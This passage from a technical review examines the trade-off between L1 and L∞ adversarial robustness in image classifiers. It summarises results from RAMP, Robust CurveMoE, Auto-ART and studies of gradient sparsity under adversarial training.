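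Jin and colleagues built on the training method of *RAMP* (2024), which addresses a more direct form of the trade-off. When a network already trained against L∞ attacks continues training on L1 attacks, it loses some of its L∞ robustness. For images that the network still classifies correctly under one attack, *RAMP* adds a penalty that pulls the network's outputs under the other attack towards those correct outputs. The method kept 14% more union robustness than an earlier fine-tuning method and 28% more than plain training on L1 attacks. Some of the loss therefore did not come from a limit in the data.

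In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) took one network trained against L1 attacks and another trained against L∞ attacks, then trained a curve connecting their weights. Every point on the curve gives the weights of a complete network. On CIFAR-100, networks near each end were generally stronger against the attack used to train the network at that end. Accuracy against L2 attacks peaked at two points in between.

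Their final system combines parts of several networks from the curve and chooses among them for each input, a design loosely similar to PROTECTOR. It reached a union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100 at budgets of 8/255, 0.5 and 12, compared with 15.9% for the best earlier method they tested. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs, it reached 39.7% at budgets of 4/255, 2 and 75.

Networks trained only against L∞ attacks are also still vulnerable to L1 attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. Their accuracy against the worst norm averaged 23.5 percentage points below their L∞ accuracy, and the L∞-trained networks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. This confirms that resistance to one attack does not carry over to another, but it is little evidence about whether a network trained against both could resist both.

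### Does L∞ training concentrate the gradient?

A trade-off in accuracy could have many causes. If it comes from sparse and dense features, training against L∞ attacks should make the network's score depend on few input coordinates, and training against L1 attacks should spread that dependence over many. The gradient of the score with respect to the input measures this dependence in a network, as the weights do in a linear classifier.

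*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses how each step of training against L∞ attacks changes the weights of a one-layer model. A feature's strength is defined as the mean of its product with the label. If a feature is independent of the others given the label and its strength is below the attack size ε, each step shrinks its weight on average, and the effect grows as ε exceeds the strength by more. This is the same cut-off as in soft thresholding.

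They then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each input feature contributed to real models' predictions. This method averages the gradient for each feature along a straight path from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies it by the feature's change along that path. They measured how concentrated the contributions were with the Gini index, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a few features dominate. The table shows how much the index rose, compared with ordinary training, under L∞ training and under ordinary training with an L1 penalty on the weights.

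| Dataset | Model | Rise with L∞ training | Rise with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Deep network | 0.06 | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10 | Deep network | 0.081 | 0.022 |
| Mushroom | Logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Spambase | Logistic regression | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The two methods have nearly the same effect in logistic regression, which is consistent with the dual-norm argument for linear models, but the weight penalty does little in the deep networks. A deep network with many small weights can still depend on every pixel, so testing the mechanism requires measuring gradients or contributions.

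Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They measured the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold, but that share can rise just because L∞ training makes the whole gradient smaller. They therefore also measured Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't depend on the gradient's overall size. Hoyer sparsity is 0 when all entries have the same magnitude and 1 when only one entry is nonzero.

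Hoyer sparsity rose with the L∞ training budget on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. Training against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 made the gradients smaller but no sparser, and at larger budgets slightly less sparse. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, had a minimal effect. The concentration therefore seems to come from the L∞ norm in particular, as the dual-norm argument predicts.

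The effect can be small, however. For a two-layer network that told frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, L∞ training raised Hoyer sparsity from about 0.12 to 0.20. A measure from Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, makes these numbers easier to interpret. For a gradient g, they compute

(‖g‖1/‖g‖2)²,

which equals k when the gradient is spread evenly over k inputs and is zero elsewhere. Over 3,072 inputs, a Hoyer sparsity of 0.12 corresponds to about 2,390 inputs and 0.20 to about 1,980. A list of 3,072 random draws from a normal distribution would give about 1,960. In the toy task, the L∞ specialist uses one feature out of 10,001.

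Lunk and colleagues also proved a theorem about why the gradients become sparser. It covers two-layer networks trained with a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit where the data and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks to zero. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible clean loss, training then selects one that minimises the average dual norm of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. This resembles Xu and colleagues' result for support vector machines.

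An example illustrating the theorem uses points in a plane, with both labels equally likely inside a central square, so any boundary through the square is equally accurate. L∞ training produced a boundary with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient depends on only one coordinate, while L2 training produced a roughly diagonal one. The theorem thus explains which of several equally accurate classifiers training produces. The toy task is different because a classifier that resists the L∞ attack there has lower clean accuracy.

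Concentrated gradients are not always a sign of L∞ robustness. Mehouachi and Jabari studied networks trained on L∞ attacks that take a single gradient step, which requires less computation than PGD. Such training can suddenly collapse, leaving a network that still resists single-step attacks but not attacks with many steps. In one test on ImageNet at a budget of 6/255, accuracy under a 50-step attack was 0.08%. On CIFAR-10, the gradients became sharply more concentrated just as the collapse began. If the network were linear within the perturbation set, the single step would be the strongest attack, so a collapsed network must be strongly nonlinear there, and its gradient at the original image is a poor guide to what an attack can do.

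These experiments did not test whether training against L1 attacks spreads the gradient over more inputs, which is half of the prediction. Chalasani and colleagues compared L∞ training with ordinary training, Lunk and colleagues added L2 training, and Mehouachi and Jabari considered only norms from L2 to L∞.

Some indirect evidence from the L1 specialist from 2019 does not fit the toy model well. If that network had relied mainly on features like x1 to xd, an L∞ attack strong enough to reverse them would have reduced its accuracy to almost zero. On CIFAR-10 it still classified 53.4% of the images correctly under the L∞ attack, and it classified nearly all of those correctly under the L1 attack too. For those images, it must have used signals that neither attack could destroy, like the medium features in the modified toy task.
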